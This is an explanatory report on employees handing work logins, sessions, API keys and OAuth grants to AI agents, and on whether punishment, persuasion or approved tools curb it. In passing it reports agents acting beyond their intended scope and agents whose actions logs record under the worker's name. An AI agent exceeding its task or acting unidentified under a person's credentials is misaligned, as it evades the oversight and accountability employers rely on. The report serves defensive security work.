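# Punishment, persuasion or better tools: how to stop workers giving AI agents their work logins

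## What does giving an AI agent a work login involve, and how common is it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a company system. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent can open the mailbox, send the email and record it in the customer database. To do this, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a system who is acting, such as a password, a login session, an API key or an access token.

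Employers usually cover credentials in a security policy, the written rules on how staff may use the employer's systems and data. A ban on sharing passwords is among the most familiar of these rules. Workers nevertheless give AI agents access to their work accounts, often without the employer's knowledge. A handover occurs when a worker lets an AI agent use a credential, or access derived from it, in a way the employer has not approved. Because the definition depends on approval, the same action can be ordinary work at one company and a breach of policy at another.

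Suppose a sales manager ends each week with several dozen records to update in her company's customer relationship management system (CRM), the sales team's customer database. She has to enter who called, what they wanted and when to ring back. An agent could do this in minutes, but her employer has not connected one to the CRM, and she expects a request to the IT department to take weeks. If she gives an agent her own login, it can start immediately.

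### The main forms of handover

The crudest method is to type the password into the chat. The sales manager puts the address of the CRM, her user name and her password into the prompt (the instruction she gives the agent) and asks the agent to update the records. The agent opens the login page and signs in as she would. Because a password can't be restricted to one task, the agent can then do everything her account can do, including reading every customer file she can see, exporting the list and deleting entries. If her employer uses single sign-on, where one password opens many systems, the password may also give the agent access to her email and the shared files. A second login step, such as a code sent to her phone, makes this more awkward, but she can pass on the code too.

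This access lasts until somebody changes the password. If the employer does not require regular changes, that may take years, and in the meantime the password remains in a chat history on servers the employer does not control. Workers who build an agent for repeated use sometimes write the login into its standing instructions. Nudge Security, whose software looks for AI tools inside businesses, lists credentials in agent instructions among the risks it searches for, along with agents that anyone in the organisation can use. The two risks together are worse than either alone, because a colleague who runs the sales manager's agent then works with her access, and the CRM logs all of these actions under her name.

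She can also give an agent access without typing anything. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file in the browser and then treats whoever presents that file as the same person. This is called a login session, and an agent that works inside the browser can use it. CRM Sentry's *AI Agents in CRM Security* describes agents that operate a CRM's web pages through a logged-in user's session. This can give the agent wider access than a typed password would, because a browser on a working day is often signed in to the mailbox, the calendar and the expenses system as well as the CRM. It may still feel harmless, because the agent never learns the password.

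A session ends when the worker signs out or reaches the system's time limit, which is an hour in some systems and weeks in others. In practice, the agent regains access each time she signs in and starts it again. Some agents run a browser on the provider's servers rather than on her laptop, so the session can stay open after she shuts it. Here too, the log records her name. The security firm Token built a browser agent to test this, and The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026) reports that the agent took on the user's privileges, which obscured both the agent's identity and the limits of its task.

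An API key is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a user name and password. (API stands for application programming interface, the means by which other software connects to a system.) Suppose the sales manager installs an agent on her laptop. Following the setup guide, she creates a key on the CRM's settings page and pastes it into a settings file that the agent reads. Some systems let the user limit a key to a few permissions, while others issue personal keys that carry all of the owner's rights. Many keys have no expiry date and work until someone cancels them. Anyone who copies the file can use the key too. Because the key replaces the login page, no code goes to her phone when the agent connects. The log shows her name, as the key's owner, unless the employer has set up a separate account for the software.

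The remaining form, an OAuth grant, looks the least like giving anything away. It is a permission, given by clicking "allow", that lets one service act in an account without having its password. The sales manager chooses "connect" in the agent's menu, the CRM shows her a page listing the permissions the agent is requesting, and she agrees. The CRM then issues the agent its own credential, called an access token, which can be limited to those permissions. An OAuth grant can therefore give much less access than a password, but it may not, because many people click past the list and some services request every permission.

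OAuth grants also stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, according to Markovic's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which reports Nudge Security's latest data. Changing a password does not necessarily end a grant, so a worker who changes hers may not have locked the agent out. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole OAuth tokens and used them to take data from hundreds of companies.

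These forms overlap when a worker builds an agent inside a platform the company already uses, such as a project tracker or the CRM itself. Some platforms give the agent a dedicated account, but often it runs on the OAuth grant or API key of whoever set it up, or on a connection that a whole team shares. Markovic gives the example of a sales manager who builds an agent in a CRM that can reach whatever she can reach. The agent may keep that access when she moves to another job in the company. Its actions appear in the log under her name, so they are hard to tell apart from hers. This is also true of OAuth grants, although some systems record the connected application's name next to the user's.

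By default, agents on all these routes inherit the permissions of the employee who deployed them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents*, and they often act without asking for a second approval after the first prompt. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). A sales manager's permissions are meant for a person who works at human speed and knows which customers to leave alone, not for the specific task she gives an agent.

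Agents that nobody uses any more keep their credentials and their access to company systems, as Pogorelec found in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). Material Security (2026) examined 22,332 applications connected to company accounts through OAuth and found that 91% of the AI and automation applications among them had appeared within the previous 16 months. Nearly half had already been dormant for 90 days or more. People evidently try these tools and stop using them without revoking their access.

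### How many workers type in a password

The most direct figure comes from Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). In March 2026, the research company Apprize360 surveyed 492 knowledge workers in seven countries for Okta, and 16% (about 79 people) said they had shared login credentials and passwords with an AI tool or agent in the past six months. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all such workers, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

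The question asked which types of information the worker had "entered, uploaded, or shared" with an AI tool or an AI agent, and gave a list to choose from. A worker who pasted setup notes containing a password into a chatbot would count toward the 16%, even if no agent ever signed in with it. So would a worker whose employer had approved the sharing. The question would miss a worker whose browser agent took over an open session, because she entered nothing. It might also miss a worker who pasted an API key into a settings file and didn't think of that as sharing a login.

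The sample biases the figure upwards as an estimate for staff in general, because all 492 respondents had worked with AI in the three months before the survey. If half of a company's office staff use AI, and those users behave like Okta's respondents, 8% of all its office staff would have disclosed a credential to an AI tool. But people tend to be shy of admitting that they gave away a password, even in an anonymous questionnaire, which lowers the figure. Roughly one AI user in six is a fair reading of the survey, but this counts everyone who disclosed a credential to an AI tool, and only some smaller, unknown number let an agent act with it.

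Giving an AI agent a work login is more common among workers who use shadow AI, meaning AI tools used for work without the employer's approval. Over 20% of them had done it. Since 52% of the workers in Okta's survey had used an unapproved tool at some point, the share among everyone else works out to at most about 12%. Some people who stay with approved tools evidently type passwords into them too, so supplying an AI tool without a proper way to connect it is unlikely to end the habit.

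Monitoring software records what workers do, so its data doesn't depend on their memory. Nudge Security (2026) reported in February that secrets and credentials made up 47.9% of the sensitive-data events its software had detected in the use of AI tools, ahead of financial information at 36.3% and health data at 15.8%. This confirms that credentials regularly reach AI tools, but it doesn't show how many workers send them, because a single programmer who pastes keys into a chatbot every day can produce hundreds of events.

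### How many click "allow"

OAuth grants appear to be far more widespread than typed passwords, but the available counts are of organisations. In the November 2026 edition of Nudge Security's data, which Markovic describes, 74% of organisations had at least one integration with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and 67% had at least one with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Most of these integrations were OAuth grants that an employee made by clicking "allow". They most often connected to Google Workspace, Google's package of email, calendar and documents, so a typical click gives access to a mailbox or a folder of files. The sales manager's CRM is a less usual case, though Anthropic's integrations reached further into business systems than OpenAI's did.

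A company of 5,000 counts toward the 74% if just one worker has clicked once to grant access. The figure is therefore almost no guide to the share of workers who have made a grant, and it isn't comparable to Okta's 16%. It also combines grants that the IT department approved with grants it has never heard of, and only the unapproved ones are handovers. Okta did ask workers about permissions, in a separate question from the one on passwords, and reports that they give AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage, collaboration tools and CRM databases.

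Organisations have fewer agents than the talk about them suggests. Among those with at least one, the median had seven, about 44% had more than ten, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. One person could check seven agents in an afternoon, if they knew where to look. However, these counts cover agents that employees built inside workplace platforms. They leave out browser agents on open sessions, which create neither an integration nor a grant and are probably the least well measured form of handover.

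### What the incident figures add

Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) reports that 72% of businesses had a security incident related to AI agents' credentials or access in the past year. The survey covered 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and France. In *'The risks of AI spread faster'*, Moore (2026) says workers hand over logins, and even passwords, to make their jobs easier.

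The 72% is a share of businesses in which something went wrong, not a share of workers who gave an agent their login. It also doesn't distinguish between giving an agent a password and clicking to approve its access, because Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust*, the report behind the announcement, defines an AI agent credential as a login, token or session that an agent uses to act on an employee's behalf. An "incident" could range from a stolen customer list to an agent opening the wrong folder.

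Okta asked 292 executives whether their organisation had experienced any AI-related security issue or close call in the past 12 months, and 58% said yes, 14 points below Dashlane's figure. Okta's question was broader, covering every sort of AI problem as well as near misses, so it should have drawn the higher figure. Some of the difference may be real growth, as Okta's survey dates from March and Dashlane published in November. The countries and job titles also differed. Still, the gap suggests that neither percentage is a very reliable measure of how often agents cause harm.

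Okta sells login and access management, Dashlane sells a password manager, and Nudge Security and Material Security sell software that finds risky connections, so all of these firms gain when employers worry about agents. This does not make the figures false. Apprize360 ran Okta's survey double-blinded, which should mean that respondents did not know who was paying for it, and Okta published the questions. Nudge Security's data record behaviour, so they do not depend on anyone answering honestly, but they come from its customers, which were concerned enough about unapproved software to buy a product against it. It is not known whether such companies have more handovers than others or fewer.

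The figures are enough to make the sales manager an ordinary case. A minority of people who use AI at work give passwords to AI tools, and most of the organisations Nudge Security observes have connections made with an "allow" click. Many workers are also unsure what the rules are. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives thought their AI policies very clear, while 57% of workers found the policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. But only 6% of those who used unapproved tools said they did so because they didn't know they needed approval, so ignorance is not the main explanation.

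### Sanctions, persuasion and approved tools

An employer can try to stop the sales manager from sharing her login by threatening her with a sanction. Formal sanctions are penalties the employer imposes, such as a written warning or dismissal, while informal sanctions come from other people, such as colleagues losing respect for her. Either kind can work only if she expects it, so deterrence researchers ask how severe, certain and quick workers believe a sanction would be.

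Persuasion appeals to her judgement instead. The employer can describe the consequences of a stolen customer list and explain how to avoid them, in the hope of creating what psychologists call protection motivation, the wish to act safely. It can also answer the excuses she makes to herself, such as that the whole team does it or that customers would suffer if the records went out of date. These excuses are called neutralizations, and they let her avoid feeling guilty when she breaks a rule she accepts.

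The employer can also give her an approved tool, meaning an AI tool or connection that it has checked, offers to staff and can revoke. This might be a button in the CRM that lets an agent edit only contact notes. It removes her reason for breaking the rule without changing her opinion of it, if the button does the job she needs and is less trouble than typing a password.

An employer can do all of this at once, but time and goodwill are limited, and the remedies assume different reasons why a worker gives an agent her login. A credible penalty may matter more than a better tool if she is weighing the risk of getting caught, but it will change little if she only wants the records finished by Friday and never thinks about the penalty. Okta strongly favors better tools. It advises employers to "make the secure path the easiest path" and predicts that employees will then follow it. Its survey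 can't test that prediction because it was a single round of questions in March 2026, with no comparison before and after a change.

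## Does the threat of punishment make employees follow security rules?

According to deterrence theory, people refrain from a forbidden act when they fear the punishment, and their fear grows with how severe, likely and quick they expect it to be. *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research* (Siponen, Soliman and Vance, 2022) traces the theory, which was first used to explain crime, to the philosophers Thomas Hobbes, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. They regarded people as self-interested and concluded that a state must set punishments that outweigh the gains from crime. By 1975 most social scientists had dismissed this as too crude a picture of human motives. The criminologist Jack Gibbs objected that they had no evidence for dismissing it, and he reworked the theory into claims that researchers could test.

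Researchers in information systems began using deterrence theory in the 1980s to explain why employees misuse computers. Straub's 1990 study of computer abuse shaped much of the later work, and Abed and Weistroffer (2016), in *Understanding Deterrence Theory in Security Compliance Behavior*, count it among the studies that support deterrence. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, the online appendix to a later field study of monitoring, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) found that employees who knew their employer monitored computers expected punishment to be both more likely and harsher. Those who expected harsher punishment were less inclined to misuse the systems.

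Employers also rely on the threat of punishment. ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, describes a disciplinary process for staff who break the rules (Trang and Brendel, 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*). If a company discovers that its sales managers are giving AI agents their logins, the first response it considers will probably be a stern email.

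### How a worker would weigh the risk

Modern versions of the theory treat breaking a rule as a decision about costs and benefits. Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, cite the economist Gary Becker's view that an offender seeks a benefit greater than the expected cost of the punishment. For a worker, the decision can take this form. She breaks the rule when

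B > D × P × δ × S

B is what she gains by breaking the rule, D is the chance that her employer detects it, P is the chance that she is punished if it is detected, and S is how bad the penalty would be for her. δ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a delayed penalty, because people tend to care less about a penalty in six months than about the same penalty tomorrow. S represents severity, D and P together represent certainty, and δ represents celerity, or how soon the penalty comes.

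Suppose an agent would save the sales manager three hours on a Friday, and she would work 100 extra hours to avoid a written warning. She thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the company would notice she had given the agent her login, and a 1 in 5 chance that it would then give her a warning. The warning would take a few months to arrive, so she discounts it by a tenth. To her, the threat is equivalent to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 100, or 0.9 hours of extra work. That is less than the three hours she would save, so she gives the agent her login.

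Her employer could threaten dismissal instead. If she would work 1,000 hours to avoid that, and nothing else changes, the threat rises to nine hours and she does the records herself. But she may doubt that the company would dismiss a good sales manager for giving an AI agent her login to update customer records. If she puts the chance at 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 5, the threat falls back to 0.9 hours. Harsher penalties are often less believable, which limits what an employer can gain by raising S.

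Better detection has no such drawback. If she thinks the chance of discovery is 1 in 4, the threat of an ordinary written warning rises to 4.5 hours, which gives her reason to stop. Speed matters less in this example, since an immediate warning would raise the threat only from 0.9 hours to 1. The terms multiply, so if any one of them is zero, the whole threat is zero. Because the log usually shows the agent's work as hers, D may be close to zero unless the employer can tell the two apart.

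All of these quantities are the sales manager's beliefs. Even if a company reads its logs every night, this deters only people who know about it. People also disagree about what is severe. Gibbs asked whether a fine of $2,000 is worse than 30 days in jail, and the answer depends on the person's bank balance and job. The same rule covers informal sanctions, since the sales manager can consider how likely her colleagues are to find out and how much she would mind. Some critics dispute the treatment of delay, arguing that waiting for a punishment can be as unpleasant as the punishment, in which case a slow process might deter as well as a quick one.

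### What the surveys add up to

Most researchers have tested the theory with questionnaires. They ask employees how likely and how harsh punishment would be, and whether they follow the rules or intend to, then calculate the correlation between the answers. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

Trang and Brendel combined the correlations from 35 such studies, published between 2003 and 2018, with a total of 10,547 observations. They corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires, which makes their estimates somewhat higher than the raw figures.

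| What employees expect | Correlation with following the rules | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of formal sanctions | 0.332 | 0.278 to 0.386 | 33 |
| Certainty of informal sanctions | 0.311 | 0.170 to 0.453 | 4 |
| Severity of formal sanctions | 0.289 | 0.224 to 0.354 | 28 |
| Severity of informal sanctions | 0.227 | 0.092 to 0.362 | 4 |
| Celerity | 0.219 | 0.125 to 0.313 | 4 |

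All five correlations are positive, so employees who expect punishment tend to report better behaviour, but the correlations are modest and leave most of the differences between employees unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of those differences associated with the other variable, which is about 11% for the certainty of formal sanctions, 8% for their severity and 5% for the speed of punishment.

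Certainty of punishment comes out ahead of severity. Abed and Weistroffer found the same order in a smaller meta-analysis of 13 studies, with correlations of 0.19 for certainty, 0.14 for severity and 0.11 for celerity (how quickly punishment follows). This is weaker support than it seems, because the two meta-analyses share several studies and the confidence intervals for formal certainty and formal severity overlap in the larger one. The figures for informal sanctions and celerity rest on four studies each, too few for firm conclusions.

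The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between settings. Trang and Brendel estimate that the true correlation between the severity of formal sanctions and behaviour lies between 0.04 and 0.54 in the middle 80% of cases. The expected penalty is therefore hardly related to behaviour in some workplaces but is one of the better predictors in others.

The difference depends partly on why people break the rule. The severity of punishment had a correlation of 0.403 with behaviour that was malicious or partly so, such as unauthorised access to a system, and 0.242 with behaviour that was not, such as personal browsing at work. Trang and Brendel's explanation is that someone who plans to steal data thinks about the consequences beforehand, while someone with no bad intent may never do so. The sales manager is thinking about her customer records and her Friday evening, and even a harsh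 penalty can't deter her if she doesn't think about it.

The correlation for certainty, however, was 0.360 in non-malicious settings and 0.298 in malicious ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Trang and Brendel conclude that sanctions have a limited role in deterring well-meaning staff, but their figures support this only for the harshness of the penalty. Perhaps conscientious employees mind being found out more than they mind the warning that follows. The comparison is also rough, because only one study in the malicious group, on software piracy, dealt with behaviour that Trang and Brendel classed as fully malicious.

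The correlation for certainty was also higher in countries where people readily accept unequal power, such as China and Indonesia (0.560), than in countries where they accept it less, such as the United States and Germany (0.291). An American or German employer should therefore expect the threat of punishment to have less effect than the overall average implies.

These numbers don't show that the threat caused the behaviour. Trang and Brendel pooled only correlations and left out effects from experiments in which researchers varied the threat. Workers' behaviour may instead affect how likely they think they are to be caught. A worker who has let an agent use her login every week for a year without trouble has learned that detection is unlikely. In a survey she would report both a low chance of detection and a habit of breaking the rule, which would strengthen the correlation even if the threat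 had never influenced her. A careful person might also both follow rules and overestimate the chance of being caught.

Trang and Brendel compared studies that asked about people's own workplaces with studies that asked about invented scenarios, and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who use scenarios, but the studies of real workplaces also usually relied on employees' own accounts of their behavior. The comparison therefore can't show that either kind of answer matches what a log would record.

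### When harsher penalties fail or backfire

In some surveys, employees who expected harsher punishment were less willing to comply with security policy. Herath and Rao's (2009) survey of 312 employees, published in two papers, has become a standard example of punishment backfiring in this way. In the same survey, employees who thought detection likely were more willing to comply, as the theory predicts.

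It is a weaker example than its fame suggests. The simple correlation between severity of punishment and compliance in Herath and Rao's data was positive, at about 0.25, according to Trang and Brendel's list of the studies they pooled. The relationship turned negative only in statistical models that also included the chance of detection, social pressure and other influences. So among employees who were alike in those other respects, those who expected harsher penalties were less inclined to comply. Both papers use the same 312 people, so they count as one result.

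Li and colleagues (2010) asked 246 people about rules on internet use at work and about their personal norms, meaning how wrong they thought it was to abuse the internet there. Severe sanctions encouraged compliance only among people with very weak norms. Among those with moderate or strong norms, expecting harsh sanctions went with a lower intention to comply. One plausible reason is that people who already mean to behave well take a threat as an insult, or start to see the rule as their employer's business rather than their own.

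A survey by Jaeger and colleagues (2021), also listed in *A summary of prior studies*, fits this pattern. Employees with a favourable attitude to security policy followed their own norms and took little account of sanctions, while those who disliked the policy but complied anyway responded to how severe the sanctions were. A company-wide threat of dismissal may therefore restrain the few employees who don't care about security but irritate the many who do. Which group the sales manager belongs to depends on whether she sees giving an agent her login as a real security risk or the rule against it as red tape.

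Silic and colleagues (2017) ran what may be the survey closest to her situation. They studied shadow IT, meaning software and devices that employees use for work without approval. None of the deterrents they examined (formal sanctions, informal sanctions and shame) reduced employees' intention to use it. People adopt shadow IT largely to get their work done, and they give an agent a login for the same reason. D'Arcy and Hovav (2009) report that monitoring and security training have less effect on employees who are computer-savvy or who spend more days away from the office. Someone who can set up an agent on her own laptop is probably fairly savvy, and a sales manager often travels.

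The employer's threat can also matter less once other influences are taken into account. Guo and Yuan (2012) found that employer penalties no longer had a significant effect after accounting for workgroup disapproval and the employee's own guilt. Siponen and Vance (2010) reported that both formal and informal sanctions lost their significance when the model included the excuses employees make to themselves.

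Siponen and colleagues reviewed the field and found inconsistent results. Of 67 empirical studies that tested deterrence in connection with information systems, 26 fully supported it, 27 partly supported it and 14 found no support. Counting studies this way is crude, because small studies can miss real effects, especially modest correlations like those in Trang and Brendel's table. A weak effect that varies by setting would produce the results of both reviews, so they are less contradictory than they appear.

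Their more important criticism is that researchers have borrowed the theory without checking whether its assumptions hold at work. Deterrence requires people to know which acts are punishable. People grow up knowing that burglary is illegal, but few grow up knowing whether they may click "allow" on a page that lists an agent's permissions. Many workers in Okta's survey were unsure what their employer's AI policy was, so they could hardly have feared a penalty for breaking it.

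The theory also assumes a social contract, a shared view that the act is wrong and deserves punishment. Employees readily agree about selling customers' card numbers, but are less likely to agree about a weak password or a shortcut with no visible victim. Bentham warned that people may resist a punishment they consider unwarranted. Siponen and colleagues suggest that whether sanctions deter depends on how serious employees believe the violation is, which can differ between a bank and a university even if their written rules are nearly the same. They reject the simpler view that deterrence works only against malicious acts, because many studies have found that sanctions deter harmless-looking ones too. An act such as sharing a password can also be done with or without malice.

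People can learn to fear a sanction from being punished themselves (specific deterrence) or from seeing others punished (general deterrence). Survey questions usually cover only how likely and severe employees think a sanction would be, not whether they have ever known anyone to receive one. In many surveys, respondents are also asked whether they agree that they would face "severe sanctions", and each has to decide what severe means. If no one in the sales department has ever even been reprimanded for sharing a login, the threat may have failed because the employer never carried it out, and such a survey would not reveal this.

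### How much of the evidence records behaviour

*A summary of prior studies* shows that research on deterrence and employee compliance depends heavily on questionnaires. It covers 53 publications from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 49 used only what employees said about themselves, one combined such answers with observation, one was a meta-analysis, and only two relied on records of what people did. One study asked whether the effect of deterrence lasts. Two looked for side effects, but none checked whether they last.

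The search missed some work, including two of the field studies described below, so there is slightly more evidence than the table suggests. The researchers who compiled the table also used it to show that their own experiment was needed. Even so, adding a few studies would not change the overall pattern much. For more than twenty years, researchers mostly asked people whether they would obey a rule and seldom checked whether they had.

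Those who did check mostly studied cyberloafing, the personal use of the internet during working hours. Like a handover, it is common, usually not malicious, and easy to do alone at a desk. But the sales manager has a better excuse than a cyberloafer, and probably a larger benefit, because she is trying to finish her work rather than amuse herself. Cyberloafing is also easier to detect, because the company's network records which websites people visit.

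### What happens when employers monitor, warn and punish

Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, studied a company that introduced internet monitoring. They used a quasi-experiment, which compares people or periods without assigning anyone at random. Monitoring reduced personal internet use because employees worried more about sanctions and also worried about their privacy, but the reduction had disappeared four months after monitoring began.

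The company was a software developer in Portugal, according to Culverhouse's *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), a summary from the business school where Siponen works. The summary reports that the effect lasted about a month and suggests that employees went back to their old habits because they realised no serious sanctions were coming. Under the decision rule, monitoring raised the chance of detection, but each week without punishment lowered employees' estimate of the chance of being punished, until the product was close to zero again.

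An earlier survey supports this explanation. In *Bringing cyber loafers back on the right track*, Zoghbi-Manrique-de-Lara and Olivares-Mesa (2010) found that monitoring deterred cyberloafing only when employees expected punishment to follow.

Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) analyzed nine months of monitoring data on 230 employees at a company that punished some of them for personal internet use. The employer first reminded staff that it could punish them for this, which had no statistically significant effect, probably because people had long got away with it. After it punished some employees, personal internet use fell by 41% among those employees and by 24% among the rest, and the reduction lasted for the remaining three months of data.

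There was no control group, so something else, such as a busier season, might have contributed to the fall. Employees who are punished have often been unusually active just beforehand, and some of them would have cut back anyway. A general change in workload is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the effect on unpunished employees was stronger among those closer to a punished colleague in the company's structure, as we would expect if people learned from a colleague's experience.

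Jiang and colleagues found that monitoring had no remaining effect after four months, but punishment's effect was measured after only three, so it may not have lasted longer than monitoring's. If monitoring's effect was gone after about a month, according to the Culverhouse summary, the effect of real punishment lasted at least three times as long. The comparison between the two companies is weaker evidence than the results within one company, where a reminder did nothing and punishment worked.

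Shepherd and Mejias had more success with reminders, but the effect was brief. In their study, a service company in the midwestern United States showed about 200 office employees a pop-up message when they logged on. The first message was a mild reminder that company systems were for business purposes only. A year later, nearly the same employees saw a stronger warning that the IT department had been tracking an increase in web activity and that the company could restrict or revoke the computing privileges of anyone who abused the policy. Software recorded which websites they visited between 9 and 11 on Thursday mornings. The table shows non-work visits as a share of all visits the researchers could classify as work or non-work.

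| Message | Before | 2 days after | 9 days after | 16 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 55% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Severe | 72% | 39% | 50% | 59% |

Shepherd and Mejias conclude that the severe message worked better and lasted longer. The immediate drop in non-work visits was larger, at 33 percentage points compared with 12 for the milder message. But non-work visits started at an unusually high 72% in the year of the severe message, so some of the later difference from that baseline may just be a return to normal. After 16 days the two groups were almost level, at 59% and 57%. The study had no control group to show what would have happened without a message.

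The experiment also can't isolate the effect of severity, because the stronger message mentioned tracking as well as penalties, which also raised the expected chance of detection. The penalty wasn't especially harsh either, since losing computing privileges is much milder than dismissal. The experiment does show that the effect of a single message fades quickly. If an email in January forbids staff to give agents their logins, the sales manager is unlikely to be thinking about it in March.

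*Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2020) reports the clearest case of punishment changing security behaviour. The researchers sent employees fake phishing emails, which are messages designed to trick people into giving away information or opening something harmful. Employees punished for falling for one were less likely to fall for another. Siponen and colleagues counted this as the only field experiment in their review that examined how punishment affects actual policy violations.

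An employee who gives an agent a login does so deliberately, unlike one who is deceived by a phishing email. Punishment may have made employees read their email more carefully without changing how they weigh risks and benefits. The sales manager knows she is giving the agent her password, so more care would help only if she had not realised how much access it provides.

### Prompts and blocks in place of threats

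Software can also intervene while employees are using it. *To monitor or not to monitor* (Glassman, Prosch and Shao, 2015) analysed 180 days of web records for 202 users at a mid-sized American company. The company's filter blocked some websites outright and limited each employee to 90 minutes a day on leisure sites, in steps of 10 minutes. When the filter could not classify a site as work-related or not, it prompted the employee to confirm that the visit was for work, then allowed five minutes of access before prompting again.

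The confirmation prompts had the strongest relationship with appropriate internet use. Their standardised coefficient, which measures how far one quantity rises with another on a common scale, was 0.411, compared with 0.244 for blocking and 0.184 for quotas. Glassman and colleagues argue that people respond well to being trusted to judge for themselves.

The data can't support that conclusion. "Appropriate use" was the number of visits a person made to approved work sites, and the other variables were the number of times the same person met a block, a quota page or a prompt. Someone who spends all day on the web will score higher on all of these counts than someone who rarely uses it, so the coefficients could be positive even if the filter had no effect on anybody. The study had no period or group without the filter, so the data don't show whether the filter changed how people browsed.

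The prompts also carried a threat, because the company had reprimanded employees who misused them. That threat may be part of their appeal. A prompt could ask the sales manager, when she is about to connect an agent, whether the company has approved it. Unlike a yearly policy email, this would remind her of the rule as she makes the decision and show her that the company can see the connection. This research did not test whether such a prompt stops employees from handing over their logins.

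The evidence on complete blocking is somewhat better, though it concerns working time rather than security. In *Less Is Not Always More*, Chen and Chan (2026) ran a four-week randomised experiment that blocked social media in different ways for 217 people in the United States. A complete block reduced the time people spent working, while a partial one increased it, and introducing a block gradually worked better than doing so abruptly. Chan explains in the Carlson School's *Do Social Media Blockers Actually Boost Productivity* that heavy users need time to wean themselves off. That reason hardly applies to customer records. An employer that blocked every AI tool at once would face a different problem, because the sales manager would still have the same dull task and no permitted way to speed it up.

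### The cost in goodwill

Monitoring also led employees at the Portuguese company to do less of what psychologists call organisational citizenship behaviour, the useful things that nobody pays them to do, such as praising the company to outsiders or protecting its property. When Jiang and colleagues measured again after four months, employees' personal internet use had gone back up, but their citizenship behaviour was still reduced.

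Related work by members of the same group reached similar conclusions. Jiang, Siponen and Tsohou (2019), in *A Field Experiment for Understanding the Unintended Impact of Internet Monitoring*, found that monitoring made employees less satisfied with the internet policy and less interested in their work for its own sake, although it slightly increased their motivation to work for outside rewards. Jiang, in *Understanding the Impact of Cyberloafing-Related Internet Monitoring*, adds that monitoring can improve job performance by reducing cyberloafing but harms it by weakening interest in the work. The group's experiments may overlap, so these papers should not count as fully independent evidence. The experiments are also small. *Examining the Side Effects of Organizational Internet Monitoring on Employees* describes a field experiment with 70 employees of a software company.

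Surveys by other researchers give some independent support. *A summary of prior studies* includes Khansa and colleagues (2018), who found that monitoring controlled cyberloafing but reduced loyalty, and Posey and colleagues (2011), who found that monitoring was associated with more computer abuse by staff. Both studies rely on self-reports, and in the Posey study, employers with more abuse may have chosen to monitor more.

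Siponen and colleagues describe a United Nations medical research centre where managers imposed heavy controls on everyone after computer crimes there. Researchers who had no part in the crimes felt alienated, and most of the centre's projects finished late and over budget.

Some kinds of monitoring may do less harm. According to the Culverhouse summary, Jiang and colleagues suggest that employers show employees a weekly record of their own internet use and let them correct themselves. An employer could do the same with agents by sending the sales manager a list of every application that can act in her accounts, with a button to remove each one. This would tell her what the company can see without accusing her of anything, but it would miss an agent that uses her password or an open session.

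Goodwill affects security because employers often depend on workers to report that they have given an agent their login. If a sales manager pastes her password into a chat and later regrets it, she can tell the IT department, which can then change the password and check what the agent did. She is less likely to do this if she has lost goodwill toward the company, and a policy that threatens dismissal gives her a strong reason to keep quiet.

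## Can an employer tell when an agent is using a worker's login?

A penalty deters a worker only to the extent that she expects to be caught. In the earlier example, the sales manager put her chance of being caught at 1 in 20, too low for the threat of a written warning to stop her. If her other estimates stay the same, she stops once she puts that chance above 1 in 6. An employer can honestly convince her that the chance is that high only if its systems record what the agent does and someone can tell the agent's work from hers.

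### Why the log shows the employee

The answer depends partly on how systems identify whoever is acting. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a technical standard for swapping one access token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Impersonation gives the agent the worker's rights and makes it "indistinguishable" from her to the system it contacts. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token can name both the agent and the worker. If an agent uses a sales manager's password to change a phone number in a CRM, the CRM can record only that she changed it, whereas a token naming both would let the CRM record that an agent made the change on her behalf.

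Employers that use Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for businesses, can already filter their sign-in logs by a field called "Is Agent". But the field depends on the agent having its own registered identity. An agent that signs in as the sales manager has none, so its sign-ins should appear among hers.

### What each form of handover leaves behind

An OAuth grant leaves the clearest record. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, a help page for administrators, the Google Workspace log records the application's name, the user, the permissions granted, the date and usually the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Only certain editions record what the application does afterwards, so some employers can see that a worker connected an agent but not what it read. The search covers the last seven days unless the administrator changes the dates, so a default search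 will miss a grant from last month.

CRMs keep similar records. Salesforce's *Monitor Usage for an OAuth Connected App* describes a page listing every application that holds a working token for the company's CRM. An application drops off the list when all its tokens have expired or been revoked, so the page shows only current access. Salesforce Ben, a website for people who run Salesforce, distinguishes applications an administrator installed from those a user authorised on her own. An administrator who knew what to look for could probably find the sales manager's agent on that page in minutes.

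Monitoring the company network would not help with these grants. Markovic, using Nudge Security's data, reports that the information travels directly between cloud services and never crosses the employer's network. Security software on laptops also misses agents that employees build inside a CRM, because those agents don't run on company devices.

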